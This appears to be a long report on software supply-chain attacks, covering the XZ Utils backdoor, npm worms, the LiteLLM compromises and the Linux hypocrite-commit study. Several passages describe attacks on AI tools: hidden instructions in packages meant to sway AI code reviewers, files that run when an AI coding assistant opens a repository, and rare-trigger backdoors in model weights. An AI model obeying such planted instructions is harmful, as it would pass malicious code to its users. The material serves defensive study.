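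*Build Code is Still Code* proposes running each stage of a build in a sandbox that contains only the files the stage should need. This protection would not depend on anyone noticing the malicious code. Compiling a library does not require test data, so the altered script would have had nothing to unpack. The rule resembles the limit on file access that might have stopped flatmap-stream.

### Which systems the backdoor could reach

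The target was SSH, the usual way to log in to a Linux server remotely. OpenSSH, the program most systems use for this, does not use XZ. But Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and some other distributions modify it to report to systemd, which starts and supervises services. The modified version loads a systemd library, which in turn loaded XZ's library. A flaw in a compression tool could therefore reach the login service through a dependency that OpenSSH's developers had never chosen. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS do not make this modification, so their login service did not load XZ.

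The altered build script was also selective. It added the backdoor only to packages in the Debian or Red Hat format, and only for the most common type of processor. Freund suspected that the restriction on package formats was there to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. A distribution could therefore ship version 5.6.0 and still not expose its users' logins:

| System | Shipped 5.6.0 or 5.6.1 | Login service loaded XZ |
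|---|---|---|
| Debian unstable and testing | Yes | Yes |
| Fedora Rawhide and Fedora 40 beta | Yes | Yes |
| Arch Linux | Yes | No |
| Gentoo | Yes | No |
| Debian stable | No | Yes |

CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz* also lists Kali Linux, openSUSE and the package collections Homebrew and pkgsrc as distributors of a compromised version, but it does not separate test editions from finished ones. Przymus and Durieux write that the release never got beyond the testing phase. This is true of Debian and Fedora, but Arch sends new versions to all its users as they come out.

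The backdoor came within weeks of reaching the finished editions of Linux distributions, and Jia Tan's side was pressing the distributions to adopt it. Jia Tan emailed a Red Hat employee to get the new version into Fedora 40. On 25 March Hans Jansen, silent since the previous summer, asked Debian to adopt version 5.6.1. Other unknown accounts backed him, saying the new version would fix errors in Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. The backdoor itself had caused those errors. When a Debian developer objected to such a large update from someone other than the package's maintainer, one of the accounts replied the next day that the errors were the priority. Debian took version 5.6.1 on 27 March, and on 28 March Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same.

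The attacker may have been hurrying to get ahead of a change to systemd. On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading XZ's, as part of a general effort to cut its dependencies. The systemd project accepted the change on 5 March, and Cox believes it would have defeated the attack once distributions adopted it. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculates that the attacker knew the change was coming, because developers had been discussing it in public since January.

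### Half a second

Freund, a Microsoft software engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, was running Debian's unstable edition. Over several weeks, he had noticed that SSH logins used a lot of processor time and that Valgrind reported errors in XZ's library. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that the server took 0.299 seconds to refuse a login under a nonexistent user name before the update and 0.807 seconds after.

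The cause was hard to find because the delay vanished when Freund started the login service by hand, outside systemd, and the backdoor seemed to detect some debugging tools. He worked out which conditions the backdoor required and recreated them. Then he recorded what the processor executed with the backdoor active and with it inactive, and looked for where the two recordings first differed. The slow step was a search through the tables of function names in the program's memory.

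Freund first assumed that someone had tampered with Debian's package, but Debian's copy matched the official archive, which differed from the repository. He considered whether an intruder had taken over the maintainer's computer, but thought this less likely than the maintainer's own involvement, because the maintainer had been discussing supposed fixes for the errors on several mailing lists. Freund reported the tampering to Debian and a private list for distributors on 28 March and went public on 29 March, 34 days after the release of version 5.6.0.

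Debian withdrew the backdoored version by republishing version 5.4.5 as "5.6.1+really5.4.5", because installers default to the highest version number. Some prebuilt system images kept the backdoor for much longer, as the section on tracing bad contributions describes.

### Openness or luck

Many people saw the discovery as a success for open source. A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that Freund could find the backdoor before it shipped widely only because the project was open. Lins and colleagues report that many experts who analysed the case believe similar attacks are possible in closed software, and they consider openness a major strength because so many specialists could examine the code at once.

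Przymus and Durieux, on the other hand, call the discovery a "stroke of luck", and the events of the preceding month support that view. Testers at Red Hat had seen Valgrind errors since 4 March, in the part of the library where the backdoor began. On 9 March Jia Tan published a new version and a false explanation, which the people who had seen the errors apparently accepted. They could have read the disguised files and the altered script, as Freund later did, because both had been public since February.

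The two views fit different parts of what happened. Freund was lucky that the backdoor had a measurable side effect, because without one he would have had no reason to look. The attacker had repaired the memory errors and could presumably have made the search faster too. Freund also needed an earlier good version for comparison, or a 0.8-second login would have seemed normal. He did much of his analysis on the compiled library, which an expert could also attempt with closed software, but he needed readable code in the public archive and repository to show that the backdoor came from XZ's own maintainer. Public access also let anyone check his account the same day.

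GitHub disabled the XZ repository after the disclosure and suspended Collin's account along with Jia Tan's. CNCF notes that this made it harder for the public to research what had happened. The repositories were back on GitHub on 9 April.

event-stream also came to light through an unintended symptom. It would be a mistake to conclude that backdoors tend to give themselves away, because the ones with no symptoms are missing from the record. A backdoor in a model's weights is also unlikely to produce a delay like the one Freund measured. A model normally does the same amount of arithmetic on an input whatever numbers its weights contain. Someone who suspected a merged model could compare its answers with those of the base model, which would serve as the earlier good version, but would have no readable code in which to look for the cause.

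### Who Jia Tan was

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly established who was behind the name. Shortly after the discovery, Fortune (2024) called the attack "probably a state-sponsored operation". Lins and colleagues speculated that a sophisticated organisation with stable funding was responsible. Both inferred this from the patience and skill involved. The administrator who spoke to The Intercept said there was no sign yet of whether it was a state, a criminal group or one rogue developer. Mastronardi (2026) writes in *Half a Second*, a book about the case, that the operator may never be found.

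Jia Tan left few traces. The name suggests someone from Singapore or Malaysia, and an account that may have been Jia Tan's joined the project's chat from a Singapore IP address on 29 March 2024. Securelist traced that address to a commercial service that hides its customers' locations. Its analysts found the mix of nationalities among the false identities rather forced.

Jia Tan committed the malicious code on 23–26 February and 8–9 March 2024, at hours that did not match the account's earlier habits. Securelist suggests that someone else was using the account, that Jia Tan was in a hurry, or that a team was sharing the work. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (Welsh, Finnsson et al., 2025) reports harmless commits at unusual hours too. Others had searched the time zones recorded in the commits for clues to where Jia Tan lived. Collin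 gives more mundane explanations for those time zones. He and Jia Tan sometimes committed work under each other's names by agreement, and ordinary Git commands can reset the recorded dates.

Welsh and colleagues also looked for signs of more than one author in Jia Tan's writing on GitHub. They measured features such as sentence length, punctuation and tone, then used an algorithm to sort the messages into groups. The messages split most cleanly into two groups. One, mostly cheerful, dominated early 2023 and returned when Jia Tan added the backdoor, while the other took over from the middle of 2023. They concluded that two people might have been involved. But the algorithm always produces as many groups as the user requests, and one person can write differently when announcing a release and when answering a tiresome bug report.

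Securelist also raises the possibility that Jia Tan was a genuine volunteer whom others manipulated in early 2024. In that case, the 2022 complaints would have been a coincidence, and Kumar and Ens would have been real people who left no trace anywhere else. This seems the least likely account, though nothing published rules it out.

Lins and colleagues consider asking prospective maintainers for proof of identity. Debian's package maintainers already do something similar by meeting in person to check one another's documents. A determined attacker could still steal an identity or bribe its owner, and a public register of names could endanger people who write privacy software under hostile governments. Lins and colleagues also recommend paying maintainers, who could then spend more time reviewing changes and would be more expensive to bribe.

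### Looking for others like it

Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, looked for others who had behaved like Jia Tan. Nealon searched the public records of XZ Utils and 19 related projects for people who had merged their own changes without review. Of 1,996 people who had submitted changes, 40 had done this at least once. Nealon then kept only recent arrivals who had done it within two years of their first contribution, which left Jia Tan and three others. The other three seemed honest. One had become the main maintainer after meeting the previous one in person, one was a long-time contributor with a new email address, and one appeared to work for the same company as the project's maintainer.

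Four names are few enough to check by hand, so the search could be useful. But Nealon chose the criteria after reading about Jia Tan and tightened them after seeing the first results, so they were bound to fit the one known case. An attacker who waited two years before merging anything alone would not appear on the list. Welsh and colleagues propose combining many such signals and report that Jia Tan changed about 132 lines per file on average, against Collin's 47. Both figures vary enormously around their averages, and a well-meaning contributor could raise the figure by doing bulk work on translations or documentation.

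Jia Tan may not have been the only person trying to gain control of an open-source project. On 15 April 2024 the heads of two open-source organisations, the OpenJS Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation, issued a joint warning, *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024). It describes a series of emails to OpenJS under different names but with overlapping GitHub addresses. The senders wanted OpenJS to update one of its popular JavaScript projects to fix unspecified "critical vulnerabilities". They also asked to become maintainers, though they had done little for the project before. OpenJS refused. Its staff recognised a similar pattern in two JavaScript projects outside the foundation and alerted those projects' leaders and the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

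Ginn and Arasaratnam name none of the projects and do not show that the senders planned an attack, so outsiders cannot judge how closely the case resembled XZ Utils. As described, the senders were much clumsier than Jia Tan, who contributed for a year before gaining the right to merge code. They were more like right9ctrl, who simply asked to take over event-stream, but unlike event-stream's maintainer, the people they wrote to had rules for choosing maintainers.

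Ginn and Arasaratnam list warning signs that include strangers who vouch for one another, unreadable files in a contribution, and urgency that pushes a maintainer to skip a check. They advise having a second developer review every change, even a maintainer's own, but concede that such measures will not stop a persistent manipulator. They also tell maintainers to watch for messages that make them feel they are not doing enough. Kumar and Ens sent Collin messages like these.

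## Stolen accounts and self-spreading packages, 2025 and 2026

The event-stream attacker got publishing rights by asking the maintainer for them, and the XZ Utils attacker earned them from the maintainer through two years of useful work. In most of the large, well-documented attacks of 2025 and 2026, the attacker stole an account that already had those rights. Theft takes far less effort than earning trust, and users have little to notice because the package keeps its name and maintainer, and existing version ranges still point to it.

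The attackers often steal tokens, which are strings of characters that let a program act for an account without anyone typing a password. Developers keep tokens on their computers and in the automated systems that build and publish their software. In *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, GitHub, which owns npm, describes a year-long pattern of malware that collects such credentials to spread to other projects and for later use.

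### Two deceived maintainers

Josh Junon maintained chalk, debug and other small JavaScript packages. In early September 2025 he received an email that seemed to come from npm's support staff, telling him to update his two-factor authentication. Palo Alto Networks' *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack Puts Billions of Weekly Downloads at Risk* explains that he gave the attackers access to his account by following the instructions. On 8 September they published malicious versions of 18 packages, which stayed up for about two hours.

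A University of Calgary course blog says the security company Aikido flagged the code within minutes and Junon heard about it within five. The warning he received, which fasterthanli.me's *color npm package compromised* reproduces, suggests a longer delay, as it says the malicious releases had started an hour earlier. Junon publicly confirmed the theft and asked npm to restore his access. In a post that Infosecurity Magazine's *Open Source Community Thwarts Massive npm Supply Chain Attack* reprints, he wrote that he "should have paid more attention" and that his week had been stressful.

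The code spread widely in two hours. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* cites an estimate by the security company Wiz that the incident affected roughly one in ten cloud environments.

The attack on axios, a library for sending requests over the web, took more preparation. Its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, described the deception in a post-mortem that the oss-security mailing list partly reproduced. About two weeks before 31 March 2026, someone posing as the founder of a real company invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding and what looked like staff profiles. He then joined a video meeting that appeared to include several people. He saw a message that something on his computer was out of date and installed the missing item, which gave the attackers remote control of the machine. He used two-factor authentication,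 but Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat* points out that this was no obstacle to someone who already controlled his computer.

The attackers published axios 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC and version 0.30.4 about forty minutes later. Both were bug-fix releases, so projects on either the current or the older line could fetch one automatically. As with event-stream, the payload was in a newly added dependency. Users began reporting the problem on the project's GitHub page around 01:00, and the attackers used Saayman's account to delete the reports. Another contributor, DigitalBrainJS, drew attention to the deletions at 01:38 and contacted npm. npm removed both versions at 03:15, just under three hours after the first appeared.

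Users of a package normally report problems to its maintainers, and in this case an attacker was reading the reports. Jia Tan could also read the reports about XZ Utils, and used that access to give testers a false explanation for the errors they saw. The axios users were better off because another contributor could alert them and npm without using the stolen account.

### Why a package worm spreads

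A worm is a program that spreads copies of itself. Package worms can spread because many people who install packages also publish them. When a maintainer installs an infected package, the worm searches the computer for publishing tokens, then uses them to release infected versions of the packages the maintainer controls. Other maintainers install those, and the process repeats.

The number of infected packages can grow quickly. Suppose an infected package reaches three other maintainers before anyone removes it, and each of them can publish four packages. The first round adds 12 infected packages. If each of those reaches three new maintainers who can also publish four packages each, the second round adds 144. Real growth is slower because some maintainers are reached more than once and registries intervene, but the attacker doesn't have to do extra work for each new victim.

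The Shai-Hulud worm appeared on npm in September 2025, a week after the theft of Junon's account. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reports that it affected dozens of maintainers' accounts and 195 packages, with over 500 malicious versions. Decipher's *GitHub aims to improve npm security after malware campaigns* (2025) instead says that GitHub removed more than 500 packages, which may be a count of versions. The attackers put stolen credentials in a public GitHub repository, where anyone could have taken them. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, told Decipher that people took this attack more seriously because it stole infrastructure credentials, whereas the almost weekly attacks before it had targeted cryptocurrency.

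Variants followed in November 2025 and May 2026. According to a notice from the AI project LiteLLM, the May variant reached over 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including one from the AI company Mistral.

The largest outbreak with a detailed timeline was ChainDrop, on 4 August 2026. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) reconstructs it almost minute by minute. The attackers had taken over the GitHub account of Jared Wray, who maintained a data-storage library called keyv and several related packages. They put malicious files directly into the repositories, and the projects' own automated release process published the infected packages. It released keyv 6.0.0 at 09:35 UTC and ten more of Wray's packages within an hour. The first infected package from another maintainer appeared about three minutes after keyv, and by 13:20 the worm had reached 433 packages outside Wray's projects.

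A public warning appeared on one of Wray's GitHub pages at 10:17, 43 minutes after the keyv release. Likhith's company, StepSecurity, says its monitoring had flagged the releases within minutes of publication. npm withdrew keyv 6.0.0 at around 11:15. Removing the packages further down the chain took longer. At 18:10, npm's default version of a package from the delivery company Deliveroo was still an infected one that the worm had published more than seven hours earlier.

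The total of 444 packages comes from StepSecurity, which also counted 2,212 malicious versions. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), a government advisory from two days later, reports over 1,300 versions. Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026) gives the figure that most reports repeated, two billion downloads a month, while Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) gives 1.3 billion.

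These download figures measure the packages' popularity and greatly overstate how many people received the worm. At 153.7 million downloads a week, people would download keyv about 1.5 million times in 100 minutes. Only some of those downloads would have been version 6.0.0, because npm's default version range does not let a project on version 5 update to version 6. The infected releases of flat-cache and file-entry-cache, two of Wray's other popular packages, were numbered as bug fixes, so they could reach existing users more easily.

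The working code in keyv was identical to that of the previous test release. The attackers had only added files and an instruction to run one of them on installation, so reviewing the library's code would not have helped. The releases also had valid provenance, a problem covered in the section on tracing bad contributions.

### LiteLLM: two approvals by one intruder

LiteLLM is a Python tool that lets programs use many companies' AI models through one interface. Attackers compromised it twice in 2026. On 24 March they published two malicious versions on PyPI, which quarantined them after about 40 minutes (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). The company tightened its security, but seven months later its own release system, in LiteLLM's words, "built, signed and published" another malicious version.

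Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the second attack to 27 May, when the company accidentally published the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but they never cancelled the master key. An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after the leak.

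The agent system needed only permission to propose code changes, but the company had given it a token belonging to the owner of its GitHub organisation. This token gave the attacker access to every repository. The attacker then stole the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights.

LiteLLM's safeguards initially blocked the attacker, who submitted an ordinary proposal to change the repository that controls releases but could not get the required approvals. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change.

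The attacker still had to get the release approved. Normally, an engineer starts a release and a special account that works only from a physical device in the company's office approves it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish bug fixes more often, so any engineer could approve a release that another had started. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

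Two-person approval is meant to ensure that a second person looks at a change, but the system could only check that there were two accounts. A project that accepts contributions to a merged model would have the same weakness if it relied on approvals from accounts. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule. They think the attacker used separate identities to keep the activity logs looking ordinary. If so, restoring the office device would not have stopped the attack, but it would have forced the attacker to act more conspicuously.

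The malicious version appeared at 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00 and had it frozen on PyPI by 13:23. Copies in the company's Docker registry, which distributes the software in ready-to-run form, stayed up until 14:20 because staff had to wake the people with access. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could run at the victims' expense. As of 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

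### Amazon's attribution and the role of AI

Several groups seem to be responsible for these attacks. Martin reports that investigators linked the March attack on LiteLLM to a group called TeamPCP, and that Australian police have charged two alleged members. The October attacker was still unidentified when Martin wrote.

Amazon blames a North Korean group, known as Sapphire Sleet or BlueNoroff among other names, for compromising axios, chalk, debug and an obscure package called typo-crypto. It believes the group's motive is money. Infosecurity Magazine's *AWS Blames North Korean Group for Axios and Other npm Supply Chain Attacks* dates the announcement to 29 July 2026. Others had already blamed the group for the axios compromise, but the attributions for the other three packages were new.

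Amazon has "medium confidence" in the link, based on reused code, similar methods and evidence from the servers that controlled the malware. One similarity, a script that runs when someone installs the package, is weak evidence on its own because Shai-Hulud used such scripts too. Reused code could be much stronger evidence, but the announcement doesn't show which code the attacks shared.

Some attackers still earn trust first, and their methods are closer to the XZ Utils attack. AWS has seen them publish a useful package and maintain it properly for weeks or months before exploiting its users. AWS also presents the chalk, debug and axios attacks as continuing the patient approach of XZ Utils, but that comparison is strained. Junon lost his account to a fraudulent email, and Saayman's attackers spent about two weeks winning his confidence but never contributed to axios.

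Amazon argues that many malicious packages used to be recognizable by their clumsy writing and copied code, but that language models now produce clean code, convincing documentation and plausible false identities. Attackers can also vary each copy so that scanners have no fixed pattern to match. Coding assistants can recommend packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register the invented name and wait for someone to follow the advice. Amazon also expects attackers to hide instructions in packages to persuade AI reviewers to approve them.

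Amazon gives no figures for how often any of this happens, and does not say that AI played a part in the four attacks it attributes to the North Korean group. The incidents are firmer evidence that AI tools have become targets. ChainDrop planted files in keyv's repository that would run the worm when a developer opened the project with a particular AI coding assistant. The LiteLLM attacker got in through a system for AI agents and looked mainly for credentials for accessing AI models.

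### What the registries changed

After the September 2025 attacks, GitHub announced stricter rules for npm. SecurityWeek lists mandatory two-factor authentication for people who publish from their own computers, tokens that expire after seven days, and wider use of trusted publishing. Under trusted publishing, a project's automated build system proves its identity to the registry for each release, so nobody has to store a publishing token in the build system. heise online's *After major npm attack* notes that PyPI and several other registries already offered this. GitHub had planned to let npm's users adopt trusted publishing gradually, but moved faster because of the attacks.

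The later attacks give a rough idea of how well such measures work. Two-factor authentication did not protect Saayman, and the email that fooled Junon used it as a pretext. Short-lived tokens help most when a leaked credential goes unused for a while. If LiteLLM's master key had expired after seven days, it would have stopped working more than four months before the attacker tried it. Expiry does little against a worm that can use a stolen token within minutes.

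Trusted publishing has a more mixed record. The axios attackers published by hand with a stolen token, and Likhith says the lack of provenance was the clearest sign that something was wrong, but npm accepted the releases. Techzine reports that npm, unlike the Rust registry crates.io, did not let projects require trusted publishing. The keyv project did use trusted publishing, but the attacker stole the maintainer's GitHub account and published through the project's own release process.

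The reform still has some value. The 433 packages in ChainDrop's second wave were published with credentials that the worm had stolen from their maintainers' organisations. With fewer publishing tokens to steal, the worm would probably have spread less, although it also collected GitHub tokens and could have used some of those.

npm also scans every new version for malware. In *Securing the open source supply chain across GitHub*, GitHub says that people publish more than 30,000 packages a day, hundreds of which contain malicious code. A person confirms each detection before npm acts, because even a 1 per cent rate of false alarms would disrupt hundreds of honest publishers every day. The scanner also misses things it might be expected to catch. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that in September 2026 an already documented Shai-Hulud payload got past it in four releases.

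Datadog Security Labs (2026), which had several of its own components affected by the axios attack, recommends that projects use a "cooldown", ignoring new releases until they reach a certain age. A one-day cooldown would have kept out the malicious versions of chalk, debug, axios, keyv and LiteLLM, which were all removed within three hours. Stopping the earlier attacks would have required about five weeks for XZ Utils and about eight for event-stream. Like locking versions, a cooldown also delays security fixes.

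One objection is that if everyone waits, nobody will be left to discover the problem. This matters less for attacks that automated monitoring can catch, because the security companies examine new releases whether or not anyone installs them. But Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor only because he was running the new version, so the objection is more serious for attacks like that one.

### Hours or weeks

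The table shows how long each harmful release was available and what is known about how the attacker prepared. The period ends with Freund's public warning for XZ Utils, and with removal or quarantine for the others.

| Case | Known preparation | Harmful release available |
|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | About two months | 52 days |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | 28 months | 34 days |
| chalk and debug, September 2025 | A few days at most | About 2 hours |
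| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Not established | About 40 minutes |
| axios, March 2026 | About two weeks | 2 hours 54 minutes |
| keyv, August 2026 | Not established | About 1 hour 40 minutes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 11 days after first using the key | 1 hour 43 minutes on PyPI, 2 hours 40 minutes on Docker |

Better monitoring explains part of the difference, since security companies now examine new releases within minutes. The payloads were also easier to notice. Unlike the selective payloads in event-stream and XZ Utils, those in axios and keyv ran on any machine that installed them, so scanners and users had many chances to detect them. The attackers could accept quick detection because a few hours is enough to steal many credentials.

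The figures for 2026 also exclude the time attackers spend inside an organisation before they publish anything. The intruder at LiteLLM had owner-level access for 11 days, and nobody noticed until the release came out.

Quieter attacks still last much longer. Amazon found the malicious file in typo-crypto while investigating the axios attack, at least a year after the attackers had planted it in March 2025. The file activated only when it received a particular kind of input, and few people had downloaded the package. If Amazon's attribution is right, the same group was also behind two noisy attacks that lasted hours. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign of eight malicious packages that began in August 2023 and became public in October 2026.

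typo-crypto is probably the better guide to a poisoned model. A model with a rare trigger would be just as quiet, and has no installation script for a scanner to flag. The speed with which people caught the keyv worm says little about how soon they would notice such a model.

The table also leaves out undiscovered attacks. This makes the recent record look better than it is, because there has been less time to discover attacks from 2025 and 2026. A backdoor planted in October 2026 that takes as long to find as the one in typo-crypto will not appear in any such table until late 2027 at the earliest.

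## What code review catches: the Linux kernel patch experiment of 2020 and 2021

In event-stream and XZ Utils, the attackers put the payload in minified code or test data, which reviewers were unlikely to read. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is a better test of what happens when someone does read the code. Contributors email patches to public mailing lists, and maintainers read them before deciding whether to accept them. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota secretly sent kernel developers deliberately flawed patches to see how reviewers would respond.

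### Three flawed patches

Wu and Lu (2020) say in *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)* that they wanted to make the patching process safer. They had studied 138 earlier patches by other people that had introduced bugs, and ran the experiment to show that an attacker could do the same on purpose. Each flawed patch changed fewer than five lines.

The researchers sent five patches from two anonymous Gmail accounts. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had accepted their paper, later investigated what happened to the patches. According to the programme committee's statement, IEEE S&P (2021), one patch was unrelated to the study and was sent from one of the accounts by accident. The kernel developers accepted one valid patch and did not accept the other three, which contained bugs. In an exchange with the kernel developer Kees Cook, Lu counted the valid patch as part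 of the study, making four study patches.

The two sides disagree about why the three flawed patches were not merged. Wu and Lu say that each time they waited for a maintainer to reply that the patch looked good, then immediately pointed out the bug and supplied a correct patch. By this account, review missed all three bugs, and only the researchers' intervention kept them out of the kernel. Neowin's *Here is Linux Advisory Board's ruling on University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits"* reports that the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of kernel developers, concluded that reviewers had caught or ignored every incorrect patch, so the process had worked.

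The conference committee found the paper's description of the patches "ambiguous and in some cases misleading", and said the experiments did not convincingly support the paper's main claims. But it also found that developers' reasons for not accepting the patches were sometimes unrelated to the bugs. This weakens the board's conclusion too, because a maintainer who ignores a patch, or objects to something else in it, keeps the bug out without noticing it.

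Three patches are also too few to measure how often reviewers catch such patches. If reviewers let through half of them, they would still stop three in a row one time in eight. In *An update on the UMN affair*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, dsommers (2021) defended the study as relevant to supply-chain attacks. The kernel developer Al Viro replied that useful research would use valid statistics and a decently sized dataset to look for what makes reviewers less careful. He also doubted that deliberate bugs have any recognisable feature that innocent mistakes lack. If he is right, the rate at which reviewers miss ordinary bugs is a reasonable guide to how often they miss deliberate ones, though probably an underestimate, because an attacker can choose a bug that is hard to spot.

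### The ban and the ethics dispute

Lu posted the paper's abstract on Twitter in November 2020, and several people objected that the researchers had experimented on maintainers without their consent. The conference chairs asked the researchers to consult their university's ethics reviewers, which they had not done before the study. The ethics reviewers decided that the study was not research on human subjects, and the conference kept the paper.

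The ban came five months later, over patches unrelated to the experiment. A student in Lu's group had sent the kernel developers fixes from a new project on finding bugs automatically. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, considered them obviously incorrect and suspected they were another test. Sophos' *Linux team in public bust up over fake patches to introduce bugs* (2021) reproduces the exchange. The student complained of "preconceived biases" and said he would send no more patches. Kroah-Hartman banned all future contributions from the university and said he would remove its past ones.

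The University of Minnesota's computer science department suspended the research on 21 April, according to its *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021). Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* reports that the advisory board said the next day that the new patches appeared to be in good faith. A week later, Kroah-Hartman still described commits from university addresses as "bad faith" submissions. Another developer, Pavel Machek, asked whether the kernel developers owed the university an apology. In *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, Cook (2021) agreed that the message should have separated deliberate flaws from accidental ones, but left the question of an apology to Kroah-Hartman.

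The researchers apologised on 24 April in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021). They explained they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have been looking out for the flawed patches. They withdrew the paper before the conference committee could vote on retracting it.

The committee members agreed that the study broke the accepted guidelines for computer science research, though they disagreed about whether it counted as research on human subjects. The study had deceived people without consent or a later explanation, and had risked putting bugs into critical software. The committee also found that the university's ethics reviewers had received too little detail about the experiment. The committee thought a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have produced evidence at least as good with much less risk.

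Some people thought the outrage was excessive. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader compared the study to the fake phishing emails that employers send to test their staff. Another replied that someone senior authorises those tests. The researchers could similarly have asked a few senior kernel developers to approve the experiment and stand ready to block the patches, while keeping it secret from the reviewers.

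### Re-reading 435 commits

Until the investigation was over, nobody could be sure that the group's earlier work was honest. The kernel's history records every accepted change, so the advisory board could collect the commits associated with the university and ask developers to read them again. The board thanked 85 people for helping, and published the results on 5 May, two weeks after the ban. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the counts:

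| Result of the second review | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and still in need of fixing | 39 |
| Already fixed by a later commit | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Made before the research group existed | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |
| Total | 435 |

The re-review is better evidence about ordinary code review than the experiment is. Lu told the kernel developers that the group had sent all its earlier patches in good faith, and the re-review found no evidence otherwise. Yet 64 of the 435 commits, or about 15 per cent, had passed their first review with something wrong, and 39 of those were still wrong at the time of the re-review. The 15 per cent figure is not a rate of security flaws, and nobody re-read a comparable set of commits from another group, so the rate for other contributors may be lower.

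Reviewers had accepted the faulty patches, but the review process left a readable record that other people could check once they had a reason to. Lasse Collin used the same kind of record to go through Jia Tan's changes to XZ Utils one by one.

Kroah-Hartman had prepared to remove 190 of the university's patches, but developers reviewed each removal and dropped it if the original patch was sound. Sharma reports in *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* that Kroah-Hartman ended up removing 37. One LWN reader thought a project should immediately remove everything from a suspected contributor. Reviewing the patches first was probably right here, because many of them fixed real bugs that would have returned if they had all been removed. The case for immediate removal would have been stronger if there had been strong evidence of a backdoor.

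A re-review also depends on knowing who wrote each patch. The university pointed out that the board had missed a visiting student who had sent four patches from a private Gmail account. Kernel developers had accepted none of them, so the omission did no harm. But the experiment's own patches had come from anonymous accounts, so a search for university addresses would not have found them.

Contributors' identities are poorly verified in other projects too. *Attributing open source contributions is critical but difficult* examined 50,328 important projects on GitHub and found that 95.4 per cent of users had never signed a commit, which would have let others verify who made it. It also found 573,043 email addresses in old commits that strangers could claim, which would let them take credit for other people's past work.

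### How much code gets a second reader

Most packages get less review than the kernel. Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, examined up to ten recent updates for each of the 1,000 most downloaded packages on four registries. For each update, they calculated how much of the changed code someone other than its author had reviewed. They could do this for 24,610 updates, most of them published by the end of 2021:

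| Registry | Median share of changes reviewed | Updates fully reviewed | Updates not reviewed at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI (Python) | 52.7% | 24.3% | 30.0% |
| Crates.io (Rust) | 42.9% | 14.5% | 32.9% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 31.0% | 5.1% | 31.3% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 5.9% | 1.2% | 48.9% |
| All four | 27.2% | 11.0% | 36.5% |

The method can overcount reviewed code because it treats a change as reviewed if one account proposed it and another merged it, whether or not whoever merged it read it carefully. The two accounts can also belong to one intruder, as in the October 2026 attack on LiteLLM. But the npm figure may be too low, because many npm packages contain machine-converted code that the researchers could not trace to a reviewed source.

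The figures also exclude files that were in the published package but not in its repository. The event-stream and XZ Utils attackers both used such files. One in five updates had at least one, and on npm and PyPI about one in three did.

Imtiaz and Williams suggest that maintainers often review outsiders' contributions but not their own. This gives some protection against a stranger who submits a bad patch, but much less against a stolen maintainer account or someone like Jia Tan who has become a maintainer.

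### What reviewers notice

A second reader can also miss a visible flaw. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them working software engineers, to review a code change with two planted security flaws. The code wrote sensitive information into an error message and protected passwords with MD5, an algorithm experts have long considered broken. Some participants received no special instructions, some were told to look for security problems, and others also received a checklist.

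Of the 33 people given no special instructions, one noticed the first flaw (3 per cent) and seven noticed the second (21 per cent). Of the 41 told only to look for security problems, 46 per cent noticed the first and 61 per cent noticed the second. Checklists did not improve the results further, even when the researchers wrote one specifically for the change under review.

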